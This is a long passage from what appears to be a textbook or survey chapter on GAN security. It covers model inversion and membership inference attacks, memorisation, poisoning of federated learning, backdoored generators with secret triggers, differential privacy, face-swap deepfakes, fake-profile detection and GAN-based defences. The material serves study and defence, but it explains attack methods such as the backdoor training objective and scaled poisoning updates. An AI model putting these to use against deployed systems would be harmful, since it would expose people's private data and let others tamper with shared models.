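The 89% is the share of failed reconstructions that the classifier accepted, not the share of reported successes that were false. If 80 of 100 reconstructions resemble the person and the classifier accepts all 80, it would also accept about 18 of the other 20, so the measured attack accuracy would be about 98% instead of 80%. Ho and colleagues report high false-positive rates for the usual method across 27 combinations of attacks, models and datasets. They propose judging reconstructions with language models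 that can interpret images, because these models were not trained on the private data.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that standard tests underestimate leakage. Researchers usually test a defence with a fixed attack, but some defences work by disrupting the gradients that this attack follows. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and made its steps ten times larger. On FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was against a defence called NegLS.

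The recognition rate also depended heavily on the evaluation classifier. For reconstructions from one adversarially trained target model, the standard evaluation classifier recognised 43%, but an adversarially trained one recognised 90%. Adversarial training makes a model rely more on features that people can see, so the standard classifier may have missed real likenesses.

Both findings can be true. An attack can be too weak to reveal what a model leaks, and the classifier can accept bad reconstructions while missing good ones. Some of the increases that Smith and colleagues measured with the standard classifier may also be the kind of false positives that Ho and colleagues describe. The adversarially trained classifier reduces this problem but isn't a substitute for testing with people.

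Smith and colleagues also found that models that resist adversarial examples tend to leak faces that are more recognisable. This fits the theory of brittle features, because an attacker can recover less of a visible face from a model that relies on faint patterns. Using adversarial training to protect a face-recognition model from evasion may therefore make the model easier to invert.

### Membership inference against GANs

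A hospital might train a GAN on the records of patients with a certain disease and publish only the generator. Anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the training data then knows that the person has the disease. A membership inference attack gives each record $x$ a score $f(x)$ and answers "member" if the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. *Risk In Context* (2025) writes the attack as

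$$A(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > \gamma, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The true positive rate is the share of real members that the attack identifies. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Suppose that 1,000 of a city's 100,000 patients were in the training data, and compare a strict threshold with a loose one:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Members identified | Non-members accused | Share of "member" answers that are right |
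|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Loose | 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |

If half the test records are members, the loose threshold is more accurate (60% compared with about 52%). But its positive predictions are almost useless, while the strict threshold identifies 50 patients whose probability of membership rises from 1% to about one in three. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

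*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models. The attacks use the discriminator, which is trained on the real data and may score those examples higher than new ones. An attacker who has the discriminator can rank records by score. One who has only the generator's output can train another GAN on it and use that GAN's discriminator instead. Hayes and colleagues tested the attacks on faces, everyday objects and medical images of the eye. Some of the defences they tried failed, and the others made GAN training much less stable or the samples much worse.

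*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a taxonomy of these attacks. The attacker's level of access makes a large difference. An attacker with the generator's parameters can search for the input that comes closest to reproducing a record, but one with only a published set of samples can just check whether any of them is a close match.

A record's closeness to generated data is not enough to show membership, because a typical record is close to many others whether or not the model trained on it. Some attacks therefore compare the synthetic data with a reference dataset. Suppose a published synthetic dataset contains 200 records similar to an ordinary patient's, and a reference dataset of the same size contains 190. The difference is weak evidence that the patient was in the training data. If the synthetic dataset contains five records similar to that of a 104-year-old with a rare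 condition, and reference datasets of this size usually contain none, that patient was probably in the training data. Unusual people are often the easiest to identify with this method.

*Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) also considers whether a model was trained on an entire dataset, which a regulator might want to know. Weak evidence about each record can add up. If membership raises the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, one record reveals almost nothing, but the average over 1,000 records would be about three standard errors higher than expected by chance. The paper found GANs less vulnerable than variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data and reconstruct them.

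### Memorisation in GANs and diffusion models

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a powerful enough diffusion model, if trained perfectly, would output only training examples. The theorem about the ideal GAN implies the same when $p_{\text{data}}$ stands for a finite dataset, because the generator would have to reproduce exactly those examples. Real models memorise less because their networks are limited and their training is imperfect.

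Diffusion models learn directly from training examples, whereas a GAN's generator is never given them. Carlini and others compared the two in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, membership inference identified 50% of the diffusion models' training examples but less than 30% of the GANs'. The best diffusion model also memorised twice as many images as StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN with the same image quality as measured by FID. Among the GANs, those with better image quality memorised more, and StyleGAN-ADA memorised three times as many images as the weakest ones.

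Carlini and others call GANs significantly more private than diffusion models under default training settings, but a true positive rate near 30% is still a serious leak. In the example of the 100,000 patients, an attack with that rate would correctly identify 300 members and wrongly label 99 other people as members, so three quarters of the people it labeled as members would be members. For the diffusion model, the share would be 83%.

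Pham's experiments with diffusion models showed that small training sets make copying more likely. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compared diffusion models with GANs on brain scans and chest X-rays and concluded that diffusion models trained on few patients or images are likely to memorise them. Most of the medical papers it reviewed did not mention memorisation. This is a concern because medical datasets are often small.

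A model trained on a large dataset can still memorise some of its images. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model can memorise training images that appear many times while producing new images based on the rest. A model may therefore copy little on average even if it badly exposes a few people.

Checking outputs for copies does not detect every leak. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that as diffusion models train for longer, they become better at removing noise from training images than from new ones, even when their outputs are not copies. An attacker with access to the model could use this difference as a membership score. For GANs, *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) warns that the lack of output variety caused by mode collapse can hide memorisation.

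### Poisoning with generators and backdoors in them

PoisonGAN uses the idea behind the attack by Hitaj and colleagues to corrupt a shared model rather than extract participants' data. The attacker joins federated learning and trains a generator against the shared model to imitate other participants' data. They give the generated examples wrong labels, train on them and upload the resulting changes to the model. The generator supplies the examples of the target class that a poisoner would normally need to have already. The server can't inspect the false examples, because no participant shares its data.

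Averaging weakens this attack too, but the attacker can multiply their changes before uploading them. If the server averages 100 equally weighted contributions, multiplying one by 100 cancels the effect of averaging on it. But a contribution that large is easy to notice, and limiting the size of each contribution would remove most of the advantage. The attacker would then need to control many participants or keep poisoning the model over many rounds.

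In 2021, Rawat and others described backdoors in the generator itself. Many people download finished generators because training one takes a lot of data and computation, and an attacker can publish a corrupted one. It behaves normally for ordinary random inputs but produces an output of the attacker's choice for a secret trigger input. In outline, an attacker who starts with a clean generator $G$ can train the corrupted version $G'$ to solve

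$$\min_{G'} \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\|G'(z) - G(z)\|^2\right] + \lambda\,\|G'(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2.$$

The first term keeps ordinary outputs unchanged, and the second makes the trigger produce the target output $x_{\text{target}}$.

Looking at samples is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. Suppose the generator takes 100 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and the trigger is a list in which every number is above 3. Each number exceeds 3 about 0.13% of the time, so the probability that all 100 do is around $10^{-287}$. A user who can examine the parameters has a better chance of finding the backdoor, for example by searching for inputs that lead to unusual outputs.

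For the same reason, a user who draws random inputs will almost never activate the backdoor by accident. The attacker has to feed the trigger to the generator, perhaps through a service that accepts users' inputs or by tampering with the program that supplies the random numbers. This makes the attack less direct than a backdoor in a classifier, where anyone who can show the system an image may be able to supply the trigger.

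### Differential privacy and its costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method $M$ provides it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(B) \in S) + \delta.$$

Smaller values mean stronger protection. The definition also limits every membership inference attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

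$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false positive rate, although known attacks may still identify few members.

The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient during training and adds random noise to the total. In a GAN, only the discriminator uses real data, so only its updates need this protection. The generator learns from the protected discriminator, and further computation can't weaken the privacy guarantee. A hospital can therefore publish the generator and any number of samples without further loss of privacy.

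However, the noise makes the discriminator's feedback to the generator less accurate, which lowers the quality of the samples. Patterns shared by thousands of patients can survive the noise, but a pattern found in only five may disappear, because the method has to hide each patient's contribution. Differentially private data may therefore be least useful for studying rare conditions, whose patients are also the most exposed without protection.

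Hitaj and colleagues tested their attack on collaborative learning against differential privacy with a budget ($\varepsilon$) of 10 or 100 per shared parameter. The attack still worked, but budgets this large guarantee almost no privacy. With a budget of 0.01 the attack failed, but only because the shared model had learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues likewise found it difficult to train useful face-recognition models with differential privacy, and tested their inversion attack on handwritten digits instead.

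The attack on digits still revealed private information at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a strict privacy setting. This is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy, which hides whether any one image was in the training data but doesn't stop a model from learning what a class looks like from thousands of images. If every image in a class shows the same person, protecting each image separately does not hide that person's face.

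Protecting all of a participant's data together would address this problem. Hitaj and colleagues said it would stop their attack, but they did not know how to build a working system with it. Melis and colleagues tried such a method, designed for thousands of users, but the shared model failed to learn with their much smaller groups.

### Whether synthetic data protect people

Companies and hospitals often propose to share synthetic records in place of real ones. The experiments on GANs show that generated output can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, even though synthetic data may seem anonymous because each record describes nobody in particular. A generator without differential privacy has no built-in limit on what it reveals.

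Recent studies of tabular data, such as medical or financial records, mostly test diffusion models and other newer generators. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) attacks tabular diffusion models using only the synthetic data they produce. It hides one value at a time in a person's record and measures how well a model trained on the synthetic data predicts it. Unusually small errors suggest that the record was in the original training data. The paper reports substantial leakage across several diffusion models and disputes the idea that synthetic data are private by nature.

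Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared many attacks across different generators and kinds of data, and found that no single attack was always best. Combining several gave more reliable results. A company that tests its synthetic data with only one attack may therefore miss a leak that another attack would find.

Many organisations keep their data in several connected tables, for example one for patients and another for their visits. *Finding Connections* (2026) reports that existing attacks fail to exploit the links between such tables, even after a 2025 competition in which teams attacked a diffusion model designed for this kind of data. The links may leak little, but researchers have also studied attacks on connected tables much less than attacks on single ones. A better attack may still be found, as happened with face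 reconstruction from deep networks, which seemed infeasible until Zhang and colleagues added a GAN to the search.

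## Synthetic faces and impersonation

Model inversion attacks recover the faces of real people. GANs can also produce convincing portraits of people who don't exist, and scammers and propagandists have put these on fake social media profiles. The victims are the people who trust the pictures, so the deception can succeed without an attack on any learning system.

Such a fake counts as an attack on machine learning if it can succeed only by making a model give a wrong answer. Suppose a bank's app unlocks an account when a face-recognition model identifies the person at the camera as the owner. A criminal who shows the camera a synthetic video of the owner succeeds only if the model mistakes the video for the owner. This is evasion, as with the GAN-made fingerprints, and machine learning is both the criminal's tool and the target.

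Now suppose the criminal opens a new account for an invented person, using the same generated face on a forged identity card and in the selfie. The model correctly reports that the faces match, so the criminal deceives the bank without causing a model error. If the bank also runs a classifier to detect generated images, the criminal has to make it misclassify the pictures, and the fraud again involves evasion. A generated portrait on a dating profile usually has to convince only a person.

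### How StyleGAN makes a face

Most of the documented fake portraits came from StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) of NVIDIA introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. They redesigned the generator and left the discriminator and the loss function unchanged.

An ordinary generator takes its random numbers $z$ in at the first layer. StyleGAN's image-making network instead starts every picture from the same small block of numbers, which it learned during training. The randomness comes in along the way:

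1. A separate mapping network with eight layers turns $z$, a list of 512 random numbers, into another list of 512 numbers, $w$.
2. The image-making network has 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. For each layer, a learned function turns $w$ into a "style", which consists of a scale $y_s$ and an offset $y_b$ for each of the layer's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records where a certain pattern occurs.
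3. The network rescales each feature map $x$ according to its style.
4. It also adds random noise at every layer, which determines details such as the exact position of each hair.

The formula for the rescaling, with $\mu(x)$ for the average of the feature map and $\sigma(x)$ for its standard deviation, is

$$\text{new } x = y_s \, \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + y_b.$$

If a feature map contains the values 2, 4 and 6, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Applying a scale of 2 and an offset of 1 then gives about −1.45, 1 and 3.45. The values 20, 40 and 60 would give the same result, because the subtraction and division remove the map's previous scale and offset. Each style therefore directly controls only one layer.

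A user can take the styles for some layers from one face and the rest from another. Karras and colleagues found that the layers control different things:

| Layers | What their styles control |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses |
| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | Smaller facial features, details of the hairstyle, whether the eyes are open |
| 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 | Colours and fine texture |

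The mapping network makes this control easier. The numbers in $z$ follow a fixed distribution, and the generator has to produce each combination of features about as often as it occurs in the training photographs. If the photographs include no men with long hair, no value of $z$ should produce one. This constraint distorts the relation between $z$ and the features, so a small change to $z$ may alter hair and sex together. The distribution of $w$ is not fixed, so the mapping network can undo much of this distortion.

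The redesign improved FID from 5.25 to 4.40 on a new collection of faces from the photo site Flickr. The public release of the code and trained networks probably did more than this gain to make fake portraits common, because anyone could now make a face without first training a generator. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com shows a new face each time a visitor reloads the page, so visitors don't even need to install software. Generated portraits also have an advantage over stolen ones for people running fake accounts, because there is no original photograph for an image search to find.

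### Face swaps

StyleGAN generates faces of people who don't exist, whereas a face swap puts a particular person's face into an existing video. The first "deepfakes" were face-swapped pornographic videos that a Reddit user began posting in 2017. They were made with a pair of autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it, though many people believe they were made with GANs.

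The two autoencoders share one encoder $h$, which produces the code, but each has its own decoder. The decoder $g_A$ learns to rebuild pictures of person A, and $g_B$ learns to rebuild pictures of person B:

$$\min_{h,\, g_A,\, g_B} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_A - g_A(h(x_A))\|^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_B - g_B(h(x_B))\|^2\right].$$

Because the same encoder processes both people's pictures, it tends to record what the pictures have in common, such as the direction of the head and the shape of the mouth. Each decoder supplies the rest of one person's appearance. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of A and decodes it with B's decoder, which gives $g_B(h(x_A))$, B's face with A's expression.

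Training uses only a measure of how well each decoder rebuilds its pictures and doesn't need a discriminator. Squared error favours blurred images, as in the example of the grey pixel, so later face-swap programs added a discriminator to sharpen the result. "Deepfake" has since come to mean synthetic media of any origin, whether or not a GAN was used.

### Whether people can tell

The best-known test of generated portraits comes from Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They paired 400 faces from StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, with 400 real faces of similar age, race, gender and general appearance, and ran three experiments with different participants:

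- 315 people each judged whether 128 faces were real or synthetic. They were right 48.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.
- 219 people first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and then received feedback after every image. They were right 59.0% of the time.
- 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 7.7% higher for synthetic faces.

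If real faces averaged about 4.5, a difference of 7.7% would be about a third of a point. Smiling doesn't explain the difference, because Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 65.5% of the real faces were smiling and only 58.8% of the synthetic ones. Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust. This is plausible for a GAN, especially as users often avoid extreme values of $w$ to prevent malformed pictures. Doing so also makes the faces more typical. However, the ratings don't show that people would act on this trust, for example by sending a stranger money.

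StyleGAN3 faces were even harder to spot. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary viewers and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. Some participants saw one face at a time, while others had to pick the synthetic face from a pair of one real and one synthetic. Separate groups did the same tasks after about five minutes of training on typical flaws in synthetic faces.

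| Viewers | Synthetic faces spotted, one face at a time | Right choices, two faces side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | 42% |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 64% |

The side-by-side test is easier to interpret because a tendency to call every face real doesn't affect a viewer's score. Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than guessing. They mistook the real face for the fake more often than not, an effect researchers call hyperrealism. Training removed this effect, but ordinary viewers still did only about as well as guessing.

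Gray and colleagues think people did worse than in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 is better than StyleGAN2. Their choice of pictures may also have contributed, because they left out faces with hats or glasses, and GANs often make visible mistakes with both.

Results for faces from other kinds of generator vary. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for under three seconds each. The participants were right 65.5% of the time. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the synthetic ones to be real, so there was no hyperrealism. People who paid more attention to how smooth the skin looked did better.

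The test used only 20 pictures from one product, and participants had seen labelled examples beforehand, so it doesn't show that diffusion models make less convincing faces than GANs in general. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for people whom the viewers already knew, in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

Ivory and colleagues also tested cloned voices, where accuracy was only 54%. People who were good at spotting fake faces were not reliably better at spotting fake voices. Participants' confidence in their judgments of voices predicted their accuracy no better than chance.

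Participants in all of these experiments were told to expect fakes. Someone looking through social media has no such warning, so Ivory and colleagues expect people to do worse outside the laboratory.

### Fake profiles

In December 2019, Facebook removed a network of 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts run from Vietnam and the United States. According to the Inquirer's *Facebook blocks group spreading pro-Trump posts*, some of the accounts posed as Americans and used AI-generated profile photos. Facebook linked the campaign to the Epoch Media Group and an outlet called The BL. Researchers at the network-analysis company Graphika and at DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, examined part of the network before its removal. They found dozens of accounts with generated faces and knew of no earlier use of such faces on that scale.

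The Daily Dot reports that The BL spent nearly $9.5 million on Facebook advertising and that about 55 million accounts followed at least one of its pages. That audience can't be attributed to the generated faces, because only some of the network's accounts used them and advertising presumably brought in many of the followers. Facebook said that the network had broken its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, spam and misrepresentation, which would also apply to accounts with stolen photographs.

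A single synthetic face can be enough for a small deception. Before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress and gave him a face from thispersondoesnotexist.com. Nightingale and Farid report that Twitter verified the candidate's account.

Cases like these don't reveal how common such accounts are. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) tried to measure this for Twitter in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. They used a peculiarity of StyleGAN, which places the eyes at almost the same position in every picture. The training photographs had been aligned in this way, and the generator learned to imitate the alignment along with the faces. For a picture with one face, they measured

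$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\|L - L_{\text{GAN}}\| + \|R - R_{\text{GAN}}\|}{2\sqrt{2}},$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the positions of the two eyes, $L_{\text{GAN}}$ and $R_{\text{GAN}}$ are the usual positions in GAN pictures, and the picture is one unit wide and high. They treated a picture as suspicious if $\mathcal{G}$ was below 0.02. In a profile picture of 400 × 400 pixels, the eyes then lie within about 11 pixels of the usual positions on average.

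This threshold caught 99.4% of the GAN faces in a collection of 1,420 known fake accounts. In a random sample of 254,275 active users, it flagged 1,181 pictures. Two of the researchers checked these by eye and agreed that 54 were very likely GAN faces and 113 were at least likely, which gives a prevalence of 0.021% to 0.044%. Because GAN faces are so rare, more than nine in ten of the flagged pictures were false alarms, even on the higher count.

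Yang and colleagues estimate that 8,500 to 17,900 accounts with GAN faces were active on Twitter each day. They call this a lower bound, because cropping or tilting a picture moves the eyes and newer generators may not place them consistently. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) used other methods in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* and found that 0.052% of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures, or about 7,800, were artificial. The two estimates are close, even though Ricker's group excluded accounts with the default picture from the total.

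Of the 1,420 known accounts with synthetic faces, 1,066 belonged to a single group that reposted messages from the same set of accounts, including those of Elon Musk and Fox News. Another 246 replied to people with fake screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scam websites, and 67 used ChatGPT to write their replies. The accounts had few followers, with an average of about 10 in the largest group and about 68 in the others. By December 2023, Twitter had apparently suspended the whole of the largest group but only 14.9% of the others.

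A Twitter user who tracks such accounts first identified many of the ones in this collection, so it is not a random sample. Fake accounts that behave more like ordinary people are harder to find and probably missing from it.

### Detecting generated images

Yang and colleagues found clear defects in 60.1% of the known accounts' pictures, such as earrings that merged into ears or collars that made no sense. Software can also look for traces that people can't see. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) describes detectors that search for artefacts and unusual asymmetry in the face, or for differences in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strong the patterns of each size are.

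One such trace comes from upsampling, the step that enlarges an image inside the generator. StyleGAN doubles the resolution eight times, from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. A common way to double a row of pixels is to insert a zero after each value and then smooth the result. A row of ones becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and adding half of each neighbour to every value makes them all 1 again. But if the generator's learned weights are 0.49 and 0.5, the row becomes 1, 0.99, 1, 0.99. This ripple is only two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, too faint for most people to notice, but it produces a spike in the frequency spectrum. StyleGAN smooths with a fixed filter, which weakens this trace, though later layers may add other patterns.

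If many generators leave similar traces, a detector trained on one should work on others. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and Owens, 2019) tested this with images from 11 generators built from convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. An ordinary image classifier was trained only on real pictures and pictures from one GAN, ProGAN. With careful processing and varied versions of the training images, the classifier also worked surprisingly well on the other generators, including StyleGAN2, which had only just appeared. The 11 included the autoencoder face swaps and other models that are not GANs, so the shared traces may come from convolutional networks as much as from adversarial training.

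Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) were less optimistic in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*. They tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar collections of photographs and images altered after generation, and concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real use. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a trace shared by different generators can still disappear when a website compresses or resizes the picture.

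The "for now" in Wang's title was justified. Yang and colleagues cite early studies in which methods that worked on GAN images were ineffective on images from diffusion models. This is to be expected, because a classifier trained to separate GAN images from photographs can succeed by detecting only GAN traces and labelling everything else real. A diffusion image without those traces is therefore labelled real. Retraining on the new images helps until another kind of generator appears.

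### Impersonation fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, recorded 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. People aged 60 or over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses. The table shows some of the main types:

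| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |

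In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. There were few AI-related complaints of this kind, but the average loss was about $224,000. The figure for confidence scams includes more than $5 million from "distress" calls, which may use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. In employment fraud, applicants disguise themselves in online interviews, and the FBI says they generally want access to the company's network more than money.

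KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not published losses from AI-enabled scams before, so the figures can't show a trend. They also depend on what victims noticed. Reported losses from all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, of which $632 million was AI-related. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams didn't use AI. Some victims may also blame AI for a fake that somebody made by hand.

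The FBI's categories don't distinguish GANs from other models, so nobody can calculate what share of these losses involved GANs. The methods the FBI describes suggest the share is small. Language models write the emails and carry on the conversations, including the thousands of varied messages that investment scammers send. Celebrity videos and cloned voices need tools that imitate a particular person, which StyleGAN does not do on its own.

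GAN portraits best suit a scammer who needs a face that belongs to nobody, as on a dating profile or the page of an invented investment adviser. Current image generators can also make such portraits, and can show the same invented person on a beach or in an office, which makes a profile more convincing than a single portrait does. Many speech synthesisers and face-swap programs include a component trained with an adversarial loss, so a discriminator may contribute to the realism of a cloned voice even when the system as a whole is not a GAN.

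## GANs used as defences

Detectors for synthetic faces are mostly ordinary classifiers, but some other defences use a GAN. The GAN can supply extra examples of rare attacks, learn what normal data look like, generate attacks for a detector to train against, or clean altered inputs before a classifier receives them. The review *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) sorts 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026 by the GAN's main use. It lists 200 under detecting anomalies and threats, 44 under extra training data and 21 under hardening detectors. The other 24 cover privacy, adapting detectors to new environments, and decoys, testing or recovery.

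### Synthetic examples of rare attacks

Suppose a company has 100,000 labelled network connections, of which only 50 belong to a certain attack. A detector that misses all 50 can be right 99.95% of the time, and ordinary training does little to correct this because 50 examples hardly affect the average loss. If the company trains a GAN on the attack records and adds 4,950 generated records to the detector's training data, the attack has about 100 times as much weight in the total loss.

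Copying each real attack record 100 times, or multiplying its loss by 100, would restore the balance as well as a GAN does. The GAN is more useful only if its records differ from the real ones in useful ways, for instance by combining the duration of one attack with the packet sizes of another. With only fifty examples to learn from, the generator may copy them. A conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive the class label, reduces this problem because it can learn what traffic generally looks like from the other 99,950 connections.

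Generated traffic records must also describe connections that could really occur. A record of 40 packets containing 10 bytes in total, for example, is impossible, and a detector trained on many such records may learn to recognise the generator's mistakes instead of the attack.

Researchers can easily overestimate how much GAN-generated data improves a detector. If they train the GAN on the whole dataset before setting aside the test records, its output carries information about those records into the detector's training data. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues want researchers to split the data first, use the same detector throughout, compare the GAN with simpler resampling and with adding no data, and test only on real records.

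### Flagging what a generator can't reproduce

Extra examples don't help with an attack that nobody has recorded yet. A detector can instead learn only from normal data and flag whatever doesn't fit. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) introduced AnoGAN, a way to do this with a GAN. They trained the GAN on a million small patches from 270 scans of healthy retinas, then looked for signs of disease in new scans.

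For each new patch $x$, the program searches for the random input $z$ whose output $G(z)$ looks most like $x$. It starts from a random $z$, leaves both networks unchanged and takes 500 gradient steps to lower

$$A(x) = (1-\lambda)\sum |x - G(z)| + \lambda \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|.$$

The first sum compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares their features $f$, numbers from an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The parameter $\lambda$ was set to 0.1. The value of $A(x)$ at the end of the search is the anomaly score. A generator that has learned only healthy tissue should reproduce a healthy patch closely and a diseased one badly. The pixels that differ most indicate where the disease is.

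The test used 8,192 patches from 10 healthy and 10 diseased cases. A patch counted as diseased if at least one pixel showed retinal fluid. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patch scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Method | AUC | Diseased patches flagged | Healthy patches passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 72.8% | 89.3% |
| AnoGAN with the discriminator's final output in place of its features | 0.88 | 76.3% | 84.8% |
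| Autoencoder with an adversarial loss | 0.73 | 70.1% | 66.6% |
| Discriminator alone, without a search | 0.72 | 51.2% | 89.7% |

The discriminator alone did poorly, probably because it had learned to distinguish real images of healthy tissue from generated ones, not to recognise disease. The last two columns slightly overstate every method's performance, because Schlegl and colleagues chose each threshold from the test results, whereas a clinic would have to choose one in advance.

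The search makes AnoGAN slow. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a successor, Efficient-GAN, that trains an encoder to propose a suitable $z$ directly.

The same idea applies to network traffic, with the generator trained on ordinary connections instead of healthy tissue. But unusual traffic is often harmless, as when a company installs new software or runs its first large backup. If the supposedly normal training data contains hidden attacks, the generator learns to reproduce them, and a very flexible generator may reproduce attacks even when the data contains none. Attackers can also deliberately imitate ordinary traffic, a problem that doesn't arise with diseased tissue.

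### Generated attacks for hardening a detector

A defender can also train a generator to evade a detector and then train the detector on the examples it produces. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes a version in which the classifier replaces the discriminator and is trained against a generator of adversarial examples. Adversarial training has the same purpose but usually searches for adversarial examples instead of training a generator to produce them.

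The detector may learn to recognise only the patterns that one generator produces. Hu and Tan's retrained malware detector, for example, failed again after MalGAN had trained a little more. A convincing test of hardening therefore needs new attacks, including some designed against the hardened detector. It should also check that the detector still performs well on ordinary inputs.

### Defense-GAN

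AnoGAN measures the gap between an input and its nearest imitation. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, gave the imitation to the classifier instead. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on unaltered images. For each image $x$ that arrives, their program looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and the classifier labels $G(z^*)$ without ever receiving $x$. The search takes $L$ gradient steps from each of $R$ random starting points and keeps the best result. Their main experiments used $L = 200$ and $R = 10$.

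The defence relies on the theory of the ideal GAN. If the generator has learned the data distribution, it can reproduce an ordinary image almost exactly, so cleaning should do no harm. The generator never learned to produce adversarial changes, so cleaning should remove them. The method needs no knowledge of the attack and works with any classifier.

A search with too few steps reproduces even ordinary images badly, while one with too many starts to reproduce the attack. In one test on handwritten digits, increasing the number of steps, $L$, from 25 to 1,600 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 92.7% to 99.6%. Accuracy on attacked images peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and then fell to 90.8%. The number of starting points mattered even more. With 100 steps, increasing it from one to 20 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 70.4% to 99.7%.

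The next table shows the accuracy Samangouei and colleagues reported on attacked MNIST digits. Each range covers several classifiers. The fast gradient attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, black-box | 21–81% | 88–94% | 11–98% |
| Fast gradient sign, white-box | 2–33% | 96–99% | 6–79% |
| Fast gradient sign with a random first step, white-box | 2–18% | 94–99% | 14–91% |
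| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 3–14% | 92–99% | 1–28% |

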